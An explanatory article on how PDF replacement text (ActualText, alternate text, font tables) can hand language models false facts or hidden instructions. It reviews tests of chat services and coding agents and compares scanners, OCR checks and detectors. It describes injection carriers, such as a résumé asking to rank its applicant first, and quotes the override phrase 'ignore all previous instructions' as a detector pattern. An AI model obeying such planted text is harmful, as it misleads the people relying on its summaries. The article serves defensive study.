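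Ollama and LM Studio let people run a model on their own computer and ask it about their files. For these applications, Liu and Ming read the text that each application placed in the model's input, so the results don't depend on what the model did with it. Ollama passed the misleading text to the model from 16 of the 25 files and LM Studio from 17, similar to the results for the commercial APIs. LM Studio timed out on three files with incomplete fonts.

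Neither application let through a false ActualText, because their extractors ignore ActualText, whether it is false or correct.

### Gemini and the 120-page file

Gemini's web chat was the only service with a total of zero on one-page files. It probably worked from images of the pages, which don't contain any of the false text. Liu and Ming then made the files longer by adding harmless pages and kept the page with the false text at the end:

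| Length of the file | Semantic overrides (of 3) | All gaps (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 page | 0 | 0 |
| 40 pages | 0 | 0 |
| 80 pages | 0 | 0 |
| 120 pages | 3 | 21 |

Somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, the chat seems to have switched from reading images to reading extracted text, without notifying the user. Liu and Ming suggest the reason is cost, since a service that reads images has to process another image for every page. That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The test also doesn't show whether the switch depends on the number of pages or on something else that grows with it, such as file size.

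The total of 21 is much higher than the 12 for Gemini's API, which gives the model both page images and extracted text, according to Google's documentation. Perhaps the web chat dropped all the images for the longest file, so the model had nothing to compare the text with.

Anyone who tested the chat with a short PDF would have reached the wrong conclusion about a long one. A contract with appendices or a company's annual report can easily exceed 120 pages, and people are more likely to ask for a summary of a document that long than to read it.

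Claude has had a similar switch, but with a published threshold. According to an Anthropic help page saved in March 2026, Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, and only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. The Claude tests used one-page files, so they don't show whether adding a hundred pages would have raised Claude's total as it did for Gemini.

### When the model gets both text and images

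The three largest American companies in the test now document that their APIs combine a page's extracted text with an image of the page. OpenAI's developer guide, *File inputs*, explains that for models that can process images, the API extracts the text and an image of each page and sends both. A setting called `detail` controls how closely the model processes the images, but the model receives the same extracted text at every setting.

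Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement, in which the system converts each page to an image and supplies the page's text alongside it. According to Google's *Document understanding*, the Gemini API has also given the model the text embedded in a PDF since Gemini 3. Google doesn't charge for this text, so a developer who checks only the bill could easily miss that the model received it.

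None of the three guides mentions ActualText or Alt or names the extractor, so a developer has to test with a file to find out whether a model will receive a substitute string.

A model that receives both the page image and the text can, in principle, detect when they disagree. If the image shows "Rent: $1,200 a month" and the text has $1,000, the model could point this out or ask which is right. The results suggest that this safeguard is weak. GPT-5.4 repeated false ActualText in both tests, probably with an image of the correct page in its input. Whether it received the image is uncertain because OpenAI's guide describes the current API, which may have worked differently in March.

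Image quality might also matter. OpenAI's default image detail is low for models before GPT-5.6 and high for later ones. Liu and Ming used the default settings, so GPT-5.4 probably received low-detail images. A newer model given a sharper image might be better at catching a false word, especially a small one, but the tests don't cover this.

The tests also don't cover any of the models that the companies now recommend in their guides. OpenAI's guide uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, and Anthropic's uses Claude Opus 5.5. These models may do better, but the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is a reason for caution. It removed three gaps, but both kinds of false ActualText still worked.

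Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper, and they describe the discussions as ongoing. They don't treat the companies' replies as confirming that the problem is real or accepting responsibility for it.

### False alternate text in Office files

None of the PDFs in these tests has alternate text (Alt), so the tests can't show what a model does with a false description. The closest later study is *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), which tested Word, Excel and PowerPoint files on four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. Coding agents are programs in which a model writes and runs code, and they can choose their own tools for opening a file.

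One of Li's five tests uses a Word report on a supplier's compliance. The report contains two false claims that are not visible in the normal view. Hidden text says that the supplier has a SOC 2 Type II certification for data security, and a drawing's alternate text says that the supplier is approved. Li ran ten trials on each system and counted a success if the answer adopted the false reading without noting any discrepancy.

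| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 0 of 10 | Codex: 10 of 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude: 10 of 10 | Claude Code: 2 of 10 |
| Google | Gemini: 10 of 10 | Antigravity: 0 of 10 |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot: 10 of 10 | Copilot CLI: 10 of 10 |

For three of the four companies, one product was misled far more often than the other. This fits the finding that knowing which company made a model does little to help a user predict what the model will receive. This comparison is less controlled than the one between Claude models, because the chat assistants got only a request to summarise the file, while the coding agents got a task suited to the document, and the products may run different models.

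The results show even less about alternate text by itself. Li reports the two false claims as one test, and two widely used extractors, markitdown and python-docx, return the hidden run as ordinary text. The certification in that run could therefore account for every success in the table. Testing alternate text separately would require a file whose only false claim is in the alternate text.

Office files could also be easier to exploit than PDFs. OpenAI's API sends only the extracted text of a Word document, without page images, and Anthropic's help page describes the same limit for files other than PDFs. A model that receives a PDF as text and images has at least some chance of comparing a description with the picture.

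Li's measurements of extractors show that when markitdown converts a PowerPoint file to text, it includes the alternate text of pictures, along with speaker notes and the contents of hidden slides. If the alternate text described a chart falsely, an application that uses markitdown would pass that description to the model, even if the audience saw only the chart.

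## Who depends on these strings, and what ignoring them costs

An extractor that ignores every substitute string avoids returning false ones but also loses the accurate ones, which are often included because their words can't be recovered from anything else in the file.

Suppose a bus timetable has a picture of the word "Cancelled" across one column, with "Cancelled" as its ActualText. If the software ignores that string, a blind passenger with a screen reader may hear that there is an image, followed by a list of departure times that sound valid. A braille display normally gets its text from the screen reader, so a passenger who reads braille gets the same list. Someone who copies the column into an email sends the times without the warning, and a language model that receives only the extracted text could recommend a bus that isn't running. The extracted text is not complete by the definition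 Liu and Ming use.

Smaller losses are harder to notice. If software drops the picture of a decorated T at the start of a paragraph, "The beginning" becomes "he beginning", and "he" is a real word.

### Formulas and charts

Without its substitute strings, a formula often comes out wrong rather than missing. Moore's k ∈ ℝ becomes "k2R" on a braille display or in an email, and nothing marks the 2 as an error. A correct ToUnicode table would fix those three symbols, but it can't restore a layout. In a fraction with x² + 1 above the line and 2 below it, the raised 2 is an ordinary digit in a smaller size, and the fraction bar is a drawn line with no character code, so an extractor may return "x2 + 1 2". An Alt of "x squared plus one, all over two" lets a listener hear the correct formula.

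According to Moore, visually impaired students in some countries have a legal right to a fully accessible version of any textbook a course requires. If the publisher's file has the strings but the student's software ignores them, someone may still have to recreate the formulas.

A chart loses more information when an extractor ignores its Alt. If a rainfall chart prints only the names of the months, the extractor returns those twelve names and nothing about rain. A sighted person who copies the page can still look at the chart, so this loss affects almost only blind readers and models that receive only text.

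### Scripts whose letters change places

The Khmer word for the Khmer language, ខ្មែរ, begins on the page with the vowel sign ែ. Unicode stores that sign fourth, after the two consonants pronounced before it. An extractor that follows the page from left to right returns the sign first, so a search for the correctly spelled word may find nothing.

To draw complex scripts, software groups the characters into syllables or words, reorders them, and then applies the font's rules for shaping and joining (Subach, 2020, *Support of complex scripts in PDF*, a talk for the PDF Association). An extractor has to reverse these steps from the result alone, but an ActualText can store the original order.

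The slides for that talk open with greetings in twelve languages, and one text extraction damaged some of them. It put the Burmese vowel sign ေ before a consonant that it should follow, and left a placeholder in the Khmer greeting where the software couldn't recover a letter. The greeting in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, came out intact, probably because it has no vowel sign that moves to the left of its consonant, as the one in कि does. It isn't clear whether the slides lack ActualText or the extractor ignored it.

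Cunningham (2016) encountered the Burmese problem while reviewing guidelines for translated information on Australian state government websites. Most of the translations were PDFs. Even using all of the W3C's published techniques for accessible PDFs, Cunningham couldn't make an accessible one in Burmese. The closest option was to embed the complete font and repair the extracted text before passing it to a screen reader or search index, but few readers could make that repair. Cunningham was inclined to recommend web pages for translations and keep PDFs for printing. After hearing from Adobe's experts, Cunningham concluded that a PDF in a complex script is unlikely to be accessible without ActualText.

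Even a file with the right strings may not help everyone. Loretta Guarino Reid of Google, whom Cunningham quotes, explained that ActualText replaces text in the accessibility interface, where screen readers get their content. She doubted that searching and copying would use it. If she is right, a blind reader could get correct Burmese from a file while a sighted colleague who copies the same sentence gets scrambled text.

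Copying is difficult because software has to match the characters in the string to the shapes the user selected. A separate string for every syllable would solve this, but Cunningham considered that overkill.

Ignoring these strings mostly harms people who read languages such as Burmese and Khmer, and a developer who tests an extractor only on English files won't notice the problem.

### What a page image can restore

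A language model that receives an image of each page can recover much of what the text lacks. It can read "Cancelled" from the image, identify which numbers are above the fraction bar, and find the Khmer letters in their proper places.

Some developers now choose between text and images page by page. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) includes instructions for a coding agent reproducing a table from a clinical trial protocol. The agent first runs a script that examines the page's stored text. If the text is clean, the agent extracts it. If the text is unusable or absent, the agent works from an image, which it should also prefer in borderline cases. It should not trust text just because it looks plausible, since a broken encoding can produce "well-formed rows full of wrong characters".

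This approach suits a page whose text is extracted as "k2R" or as Burmese in the wrong order. It probably wouldn't catch a false ActualText string, because a sentence written to deceive isn't garbled.

Reading from images introduces other errors. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) built training data from industrial reports using Dots.OCR, a model that turns page images into text. The paper describes the model as prone to hallucination, where it can produce text that isn't on the page, especially when the page is dense. In documents that consisted entirely of tables, it failed to recover the cells and how they related. A model that worked only from images could therefore misread a number that ordinary extraction would have returned correctly.

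An image also can't supply what an author wrote about a picture. If the rainfall chart has no scale, the image may show that one bar is taller than the others but not how much rain fell.

### Listeners hear the false string too

Because ActualText replaces ordinary text in the accessibility interface, a false string can mislead a blind reader even when no language model is involved. If an advert for a flat prints a rent of $1,200 but the ActualText for it is $1,000, the screen reader speaks the lower figure. A sighted person could check the rent at a glance, but a blind person would need another way to read the page, such as the OCR feature in some screen readers, and would have no reason to try it after hearing a rent of $1,000.

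A screen magnifier enlarges the page itself, so people with some sight who use one together with speech may notice that the two figures differ.

A listener is also more likely to catch an instruction than a false fact. A blind recruiter who opened Wermelinger's example résumé could hear the request to rank the applicant first, but an inflated job title would sound normal.

A service that strips ActualText before a model reads the file therefore protects only people who use the model. Anyone who opens the PDF with a screen reader still gets the false rent. Stripping can also make the problem harder to find, because the chatbot then reports the same $1,200 that sighted readers see, and the one person with the wrong figure has no easy way to check it. To protect that person, someone has to find the false string before the file is published, or the PDF viewer has to detect it.

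Blind people can also ask a chatbot about a PDF. If the service strips accurate strings, they lose the word "Cancelled" there as well.

### Legal duties and the supply of strings

Accessibility law is likely to increase the use of these strings. The European Accessibility Act (*Directive (EU) 2019/882*, 2019) has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers consumer banking, e-commerce and e-books, among other things, according to a summary by the European Parliament (2019). It also applies to any company that trades in the EU, wherever the company is based (National Disability Authority, Ireland, 2026).

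Companies can show they comply by following a technical standard, EN 301 549, which covers documents as well as websites. In early December 2026, the version with legal force is still 3.2.1, from 2021. Its successor, 4.1.1, came out on 2 September 2026 and will take legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The National Disability Authority expects the citation on 16 December.

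In April 2024, the US Department of Justice adopted a rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) that requires state and local governments' websites and apps to meet version 2.1 of the W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at level AA. The rule also covers PDFs that these governments publish online, with exceptions for some older documents. WCAG requires a text alternative for pictures that convey information, which in a PDF usually means an Alt entry.

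Four days before the first deadline of 24 April 2026, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved both of the rule's deadlines back by about a year. The department's guide for local officials, *State and Local Governments* (2026), gives the new dates. In May the US health department, HHS (2026), announced a similar delay for organisations that receive its funding.

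| Law | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Providers of the products and services it covers | 28 June 2025 |
| ADA Title II web rule | Governments with a population of 50,000 or more | 26 April 2027 |
| ADA Title II web rule | Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS web rule | Funding recipients with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2027 |
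| HHS web rule | Funding recipients with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2028 |

The European date has an exception for existing service contracts, which can continue unchanged until they expire or for five years from 28 June 2025, whichever is sooner, according to EdLaw's *Transposition, application dates and transitional measures*.

The arguments over the American delay also bear on how accurate the new strings will be. A congressman told the Department of Justice that current technology, including generative AI, couldn't reliably repair scientific and mathematical documents at scale without human oversight, and that a rushed start could introduce errors. An association of educators feared that schools would turn to "box-checking". Accessibility organisations opposed any delay. They argued that even complex learning technology can be made accessible if people plan for it from the start,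 and that postponement would harm students with disabilities. The department decided that it had overestimated what governments could do in the time allowed.

A description helps nobody until someone adds it, but one added in a hurry to meet a deadline may be wrong. A wrong description doesn't satisfy WCAG, which requires the text to serve the same purpose as the picture, but an automatic checker that only looks for an Alt entry would still pass it.

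PDF accessibility is low, at least in academic publishing. In *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs*, Kumar (2024) analysed 20,000 papers published between 2014 and 2023 across a wide range of fields, from both open and subscription sources. An automatic checker tested each file on six criteria, including whether it was tagged and had alternate text. Kumar supported the results with a second checker, a manual review of the alternate text and tests with screen readers.

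Fewer than 3.2% of the papers met all six criteria, and 74.9% met none, so at most about a quarter could have passed either the test for tags or the test for alternate text. These figures describe research papers from before the new deadlines. Results for government forms or bank statements could be quite different.

ActualText that changes the extracted text seems to be rarer still. Liu and Ming ran a scanner that flagged possible semantic overrides in about 23 of 5,000 PDFs from the web (0.46%) and one of 4,722 academic papers (0.02%). That category also includes suspicious ToUnicode tables, so the counts don't isolate ActualText. A flagged file also isn't necessarily malicious.

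### Apply, ignore or label

People who work on the PDF format mostly want software to apply the strings. Duff Johnson (2016) of the PDF Association and Adobe's experts both took this view, and MuPDF's developers kept ActualText on by default. The best argument for it is that authors add the strings where ordinary extraction fails, so software that ignores them fails in those places. But this depends on authors being honest and keeping the strings up to date.

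Specialists also disagree about which strings are legitimate. When Adobe's experts ruled out ActualText for OCR results, Avila (2016), chief accessibility officer of a consultancy, asked where else people could correct a word that Acrobat had misread without flagging it. Another participant, who signed as Olaf (2016), found no such ban in the PDF standards he knew. He argued that a file with an ActualText on every recognised character would formally comply, whether or not doing this made sense. Compliance with the standard is therefore a poor test of which strings to trust.

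Nobody in these discussions argues that all software should ignore ActualText. MuPDF's developers let the programmer decide whether to turn it off for particular files. Liu and Ming, writing as security researchers, come closest to proposing a rule for untrusted files. They accept that extracted text needn't always match the page, but they want the system that feeds text to a model to decide which differences are legitimate and to block unaudited changes.

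The harm from ignoring the strings depends on the documents. An employer that screens English résumés would lose little, since few résumés need ActualText. A library of mathematics or a service for Burmese speakers could lose much of its readable text. Ignoring ActualText also doesn't protect against a false ToUnicode table.

Labelling keeps both the page text and its replacement. Moore comes close to this approach for mathematics. His sample file holds up to seven representations of each formula, and he leaves the reading software to choose among them or extract what a particular user needs. The PDF Association's best-practice guide takes a similar approach to the expansions of abbreviations. For a language model, the flat's rent could appear as "$1,200 (replacement text in file: $1,000)", which would at least show the model the conflict.

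Labels also have drawbacks. A listener doesn't want to hear every sentence twice, and a page of German with both "k-" and "c" in the middle of "Drucker" would be worse than either version alone. Labeling an instruction also doesn't make a model ignore it.

Labelling is still the best of these choices when a string changes a word, a number or a name, provided that software applies harmless corrections silently. Screen-reader users should also get a notice that the printed text differs, and a command to hear it. Software therefore has to distinguish harmless corrections, such as repairing "Drucker", from changes in meaning, such as lowering the rent.

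## Checking the strings against the page

Software has to find a false string before it can label or block it. The fastest methods don't examine the page, while the more reliable ones render it and read it again, which takes far longer.

### Ignoring or flagging the strings

The simplest countermeasure is to ignore ActualText, using a setting such as MuPDF's. This takes no extra time, but it also discards accurate strings and leaves false ToUnicode tables in place. An employer who ignores the strings also won't find out if an applicant planted one.

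A program can instead flag suspicious files. Liu and Ming's scanner checks a PDF's objects, drawing commands and fonts for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the page. It doesn't search for particular words, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing an instruction. On 4,722 academic papers, it averaged under 0.3 seconds per file, compared with over 20 seconds for a program that rendered the same papers and ran OCR on them.

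The scanner flagged about 24 files for possible semantic overrides among these papers and 5,000 web PDFs, few enough for a person to open each one.

Liu and Ming don't specify which uses of ActualText trigger the rule, so the result is hard to interpret. If every use triggers it, then almost none of these files contained ActualText, and the rule would also flag the correct string in "Drucker". If only some uses trigger it, the scanner may have passed over other strings, including false ones. Liu and Ming confirmed that each rule detects the test file it was written for, but this is weak evidence because they made both the rules and the files.

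A rule that treated long strings as suspicious would also flag legitimate ones. On WebAIM's mailing list in 2020, Steve Green wrote that he often puts whole paragraphs into ActualText, usually because the words in the file have run together or broken apart and he can't fix the cause.

The scanner also flagged 6.81% of the academic papers for problems with font decoding. Liu and Ming examined 30 of these findings, and all were harmless. Most came from fonts that LaTeX software embeds without a ToUnicode table. The conference reviewers of their paper objected that nobody can adjust the rules to reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block files by itself.

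Extractors can also filter text themselves, but of the 16 in Liu and Ming's tests, only OpenDataLoader advertises filters against prompt injection in PDFs. Its filters removed tiny text, text squashed to zero height and text on switched-off layers, but let through white, transparent and off-page text. They don't target overrides. Like the other text pipelines, OpenDataLoader probably doesn't apply ActualText, but if a later version did, the current filters wouldn't stop a false string.

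### Detectors trained on examples

A detector can also learn from examples. *CrackedPDFs* describes one that learned from the drawing commands and extracted text of generated one-page PDFs. In a test on 2,919 files not used in training, it found 971 of the 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, or 4%.

That false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming files contain hidden instructions. The detector would probably find all 10, but it would also flag about 40 harmless files, so about four out of five alarms would be false.

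These results don't apply to substitute strings, because all the benchmark's instructions are drawn text, but its design is still useful. Many of the injected files have a harmless partner made from the same base document, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising altered files. Such precautions are necessary. A simple model that used only the extracted text got a perfect score, partly by relying on marker words that the generator had put in the injected text.

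A benchmark for ActualText would need similar pairs. For example, two copies of the flat advert could each have an ActualText over the printed rent of $1,200, one with the correct figure and the other with $1,000. Without such pairs, a detector that flags every ActualText could score well, even though it would also flag a properly made Burmese document. No such benchmark appears to exist.

### Comparing the string with the drawn characters

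MuPDF's setting also lets a program extract the text twice, once with ActualText and once without, and list the differences. In the file that Jorj reported, this would show "P1%" in one version and "82.35%" in the other. The method needs no OCR and takes about twice as long as ordinary extraction.

The program then has to decide which differences matter. One tempting rule is to count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and to flag a string if the edits affect a large share of the text. This rule gives the wrong answer in these three cases:

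| Drawn text | ActualText | Edits | Share of the longer text | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "k-" in "Druk-ker" | "c" | 2 | 100% | No |
| The sentence with "P1%" | The sentence with "82.35%" | 5 | 7% | Yes |
| "Rent: $1,200 a month" | "Rent: $1,000 a month" | 1 | 5% | Yes |

Turning "k-" into "c" takes two edits, replacing the k and deleting the hyphen, which change the whole span. Turning "P1" into "82.35" takes five edits, two replacements and three insertions, in a text of 71 characters, counting both sentences of the message. Any cutoff low enough to flag the percentage would also flag "Drucker". Comparing whole words reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it, since "Druk-ker" and "Drucker" still differ by two edits in eight characters. An attacker could also make the share of changed characters as small as necessary by attaching the string to a longer stretch of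 text. One changed digit in a page of 3,000 characters is a difference of 0.03%.

A better rule would be for software to accept a short list of harmless kinds of change, such as a repaired line break, an expanded ligature or a corrected order of letters within a syllable, and flag everything else. Software with a German dictionary could then accept "Drucker" and still flag the percentage and the rent. It would also flag Moore's LaTeX formulas, so someone would have to approve those separately.

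Even a good rule fails if the drawn characters decode wrongly. Suppose an attacker sets the rent line in its own font, whose ToUnicode table maps the code for 2 to a 0. The page shows $1,200, but the codes decode to $1,000. An ActualText of $1,000 would match the decoded text, so the program would find no difference. The attacker wouldn't even need the ActualText, since the false table alone misleads more extractors than ActualText does.

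ToUnicode tables can also be wrong by accident. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, examined a 317-page tagged report whose stored text had a lower-case v in place of many capital V's. Text-extraction software returned "COvID-19" and "SUv", though the page showed both correctly. If someone repaired the first with an ActualText of "COVID-19", a comparison with the font-decoded text would flag the repair.

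Scans cause the same problem on a larger scale. The PDF Association's *G2_06 ActualText provides correct extractable characters in place of OCR errors*, an accessibility technique last updated in November 2025, accepts a correct ActualText over text that OCR software misread. The comparison would flag every such correction because the two stored texts differ, and a person would have to look at the page to see which one is right.

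### Comparing the string with a picture of the page

Rendering doesn't use ActualText or the ToUnicode table, so a picture of the page can be used to check them independently. A program can render the area that a string covers, run OCR on the picture, and compare the result with the string. It still needs a rule for harmless differences, because OCR on the German example would correctly return "k-" where the string is "c".

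Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that uses OCR to find hidden instructions. To save time, it renders only text that already looks suspicious:

1. It extracts the text and looks for wording similar to ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "this candidate is well qualified".
2. When it finds a match, it draws the smallest area of the page that contains the text and runs OCR on it.
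3. It reports a hidden instruction if the suspicious words are missing from the OCR result.

The last step prevents false alarms on papers that discuss prompt injection, since those words are visible on the page. When Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, it flagged three, all wrongly. Two had characters from outside the English alphabet that the OCR misread, and one had very small type. The tool averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop.

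PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and it did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. But Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for familiar phrases, including "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list. The test therefore doesn't show how well the tool detects less familiar wording.

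Murray didn't test ActualText. The tool normally extracts text with PyMuPDF, which applies ActualText by default, so it would probably detect a familiar instruction in an ActualText string over an ordinary line. It would miss most false facts. A rent of $1,000 resembles none of the ten phrases, so the tool would never draw that part of the page, and its comparison ignores numbers anyway. It would also miss an empty ActualText over "No pets", because it checks only for extracted words missing from the picture, not for visible words missing from the extracted text.

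Wermelinger rated four kinds of countermeasure for cost and speed:

| Method | Effort and cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A checker for specific techniques | Low | Fast |
| Extraction based on the position of each letter | Medium | Fast |
| Render and compare, removing content that has no visual effect | High | Slow |
| Render and OCR | Very high | Very slow |

Extraction by position helps when a file draws letters out of order, but it doesn't reveal a false ActualText, because the drawn letters are already in the right places. Software that used render and compare to remove everything that doesn't affect the picture would delete every ActualText and Alt, including the accurate ones.

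It makes sense to scan every file first and run OCR, which is much slower, only on the files the scanner flags. At the speeds Liu and Ming measured on academic papers, scanning 5,000 web PDFs would take at most 25 minutes, and running OCR on the 23 or so files flagged for overrides would add roughly eight minutes. Running OCR on all 5,000 would take more than 27 hours. These times are estimates, since web PDFs may be longer or shorter than academic papers. This method also depends on the scanner, because OCR isn't run on files the scanner passes.

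### How accurately software reads a page

OCR makes mistakes too, so a check that relies on it can flag a correct string because OCR misread the page. The DAISY Consortium compared nine conversion tools on a 317-page report. In an early comparison, about one word in thirty differed between the PDF's stored text and the text Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 read from the pages. Most of the differences were faults in the stored text, such as hyphens left over from line breaks. A checker that compared every word could therefore report many differences even in a file with no deliberately misleading text.

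The consortium checked the remaining differences against the printed pages by eye. It ran several tools five times or more because their output changed from run to run.

| Tool | How it reads the page | Examples of confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | OCR without a language model | 7 errors, or 1 after the testers added French to its settings |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy the text exactly | General model that accepts images | 0 to 2 changed words per run |
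| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Text recognition with a language model | 8 to 12 errors per run, including "11:30" read as ":30" |
| Mistral OCR | Service built on a language model | The place name "Portapique" became "Portuguese" in all five runs |
| Equalify Reflow | Extraction, then editing by a language model | "Highway 4" became "Highway 2" in one of five runs |

The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. ABBYY's mistakes were mostly lost accents, which a person can easily recognise as misreadings. The misreading "Highway 2" looks plausible, so if the report had a correct ActualText of "Highway 4", the check would make that string look false.

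Tools with a language model also tend to replace an odd word with a more likely one. Several tools changed "theme" to "them" in the report's typing error "enable theme to provide". PaddleOCR-VL changed "disserved" to "dissolved", which alters the meaning. These substitutions could cause false alarms or hide a false string. If a page had an unusual word and the ActualText over it had a more common one, the tool might misread the page's word as the one in the string.

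OCR without a language model is therefore probably the better first choice for checking strings, as long as someone sets the right languages. A second tool of a different kind could confirm each difference before a person looks at it. The DAISY Consortium did something similar, comparing several tools' readings of each disputed word and then checking the page. Strict instructions also help, as when Gemini was told to copy the text exactly and stopped misreading the surname "Mae" as "Mac", though it still corrected small errors in most runs.

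### Using only images, or passing on both versions

A service can avoid the comparison by giving the model only page images. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence if a service applies it consistently. Gemini's web chat apparently failed to do so with a 120-page file. Using only images also discards accurate strings, so if the model misreads "Highway 4", it has no stored text to check against.

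The program could pass on both versions, labelled by origin, with little overhead. It could get them by running MuPDF twice, and include the second version only where the two differ.

No published test appears to measure how often a model would still choose the false version or follow an instruction in it. An attacker could also write a fake label inside the string to make part of the ActualText appear to come from the page. The program should therefore keep the two versions in separate fields, or mark them in a way that text from the document can't imitate.

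### Judging alternate text

None of these comparisons works well for alternate text, because a picture may contain no words to compare. OCR on a photograph of the mayor returns no text, so it can't show whether the Alt names the right person.

A model that accepts images could catch some contradictions, such as a description of a falling line on a chart where the line rises. It couldn't reliably confirm facts that come from outside the picture, such as the mayor's name or the author's reason for including the chart, but it could check whether the rest of the document supports them. In the flat advert, nothing on the page mentions the parking space described in the photograph's Alt, so a program could send that description to a person for review. The same rule would flag the mayor's correct name if no caption mentioned it.

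The Luxembourg government's method for auditing PDFs relies on a person to judge the alternative text. The auditor opens the file in PAC, a checking program that previews what a screen reader would present, then finds each informative image in the original document and checks that its alternative contains all the information needed to understand the related content. This can catch an incomplete or plainly wrong description, but it takes time for every picture.

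### What accessibility checkers test

Many organisations already run accessibility checkers on their PDFs, but these programs mostly test whether a string exists. PDF Association's *The Matterhorn Protocol 1.1* (2021) lists the ways a file can fail PDF/UA-1, and PDF Association's *Matterhorn Protocol checks* sorts them into tests for software and tests for people. These are the ones closest to the subject:

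| Failure | Who tests for it |
|---|---|
| A figure has neither Alt nor ActualText | Software |
| A formula has no Alt | Software |
| Software can't map a character code to Unicode | Software |
| Software can't determine the language of an Alt, ActualText or E | Software |
| Text from OCR has significant errors | A person |
| A figure has an ActualText where an Alt would be more appropriate | A person |

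A false string can pass all the software tests. For example, "parking space" would pass as the Alt for a photograph of a living room. The tests that people carry out also appear to include no general check of whether an Alt or ActualText is true.

Checkers may also cover only part of the list. PowerMapper's *PDF/UA-1*, a page about a commercial checker, lists nine rules that cover seven of the protocol's 31 checkpoints. Deque's *List of Axe PDF 2.0 rules*, which describes another checker, includes rules for alternate text on images, links and formulas, and says that manual checks are also required. The rule in Deque's *Images and Figures in PDF documents must have alternate text* tests only whether that text is present.

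A PDF can pass automated accessibility checks with errors in its stored text. In the 2020 thread on WebAIM's mailing list, Derek Jackson reported that the scanned document with OCR errors beneath correct ActualText had passed both Adobe's accessibility check and PAC 3. One of its paragraphs was stored as a jumble of letters and symbols. Duff Johnson replied that the file didn't conform to PDF/UA because its creator hadn't corrected the OCR results, but that software couldn't easily detect this. He called checking OCR "fundamentally human-validated".

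The two checkers would probably also pass the reverse case, a file with readable text on the page and a false ActualText over it.
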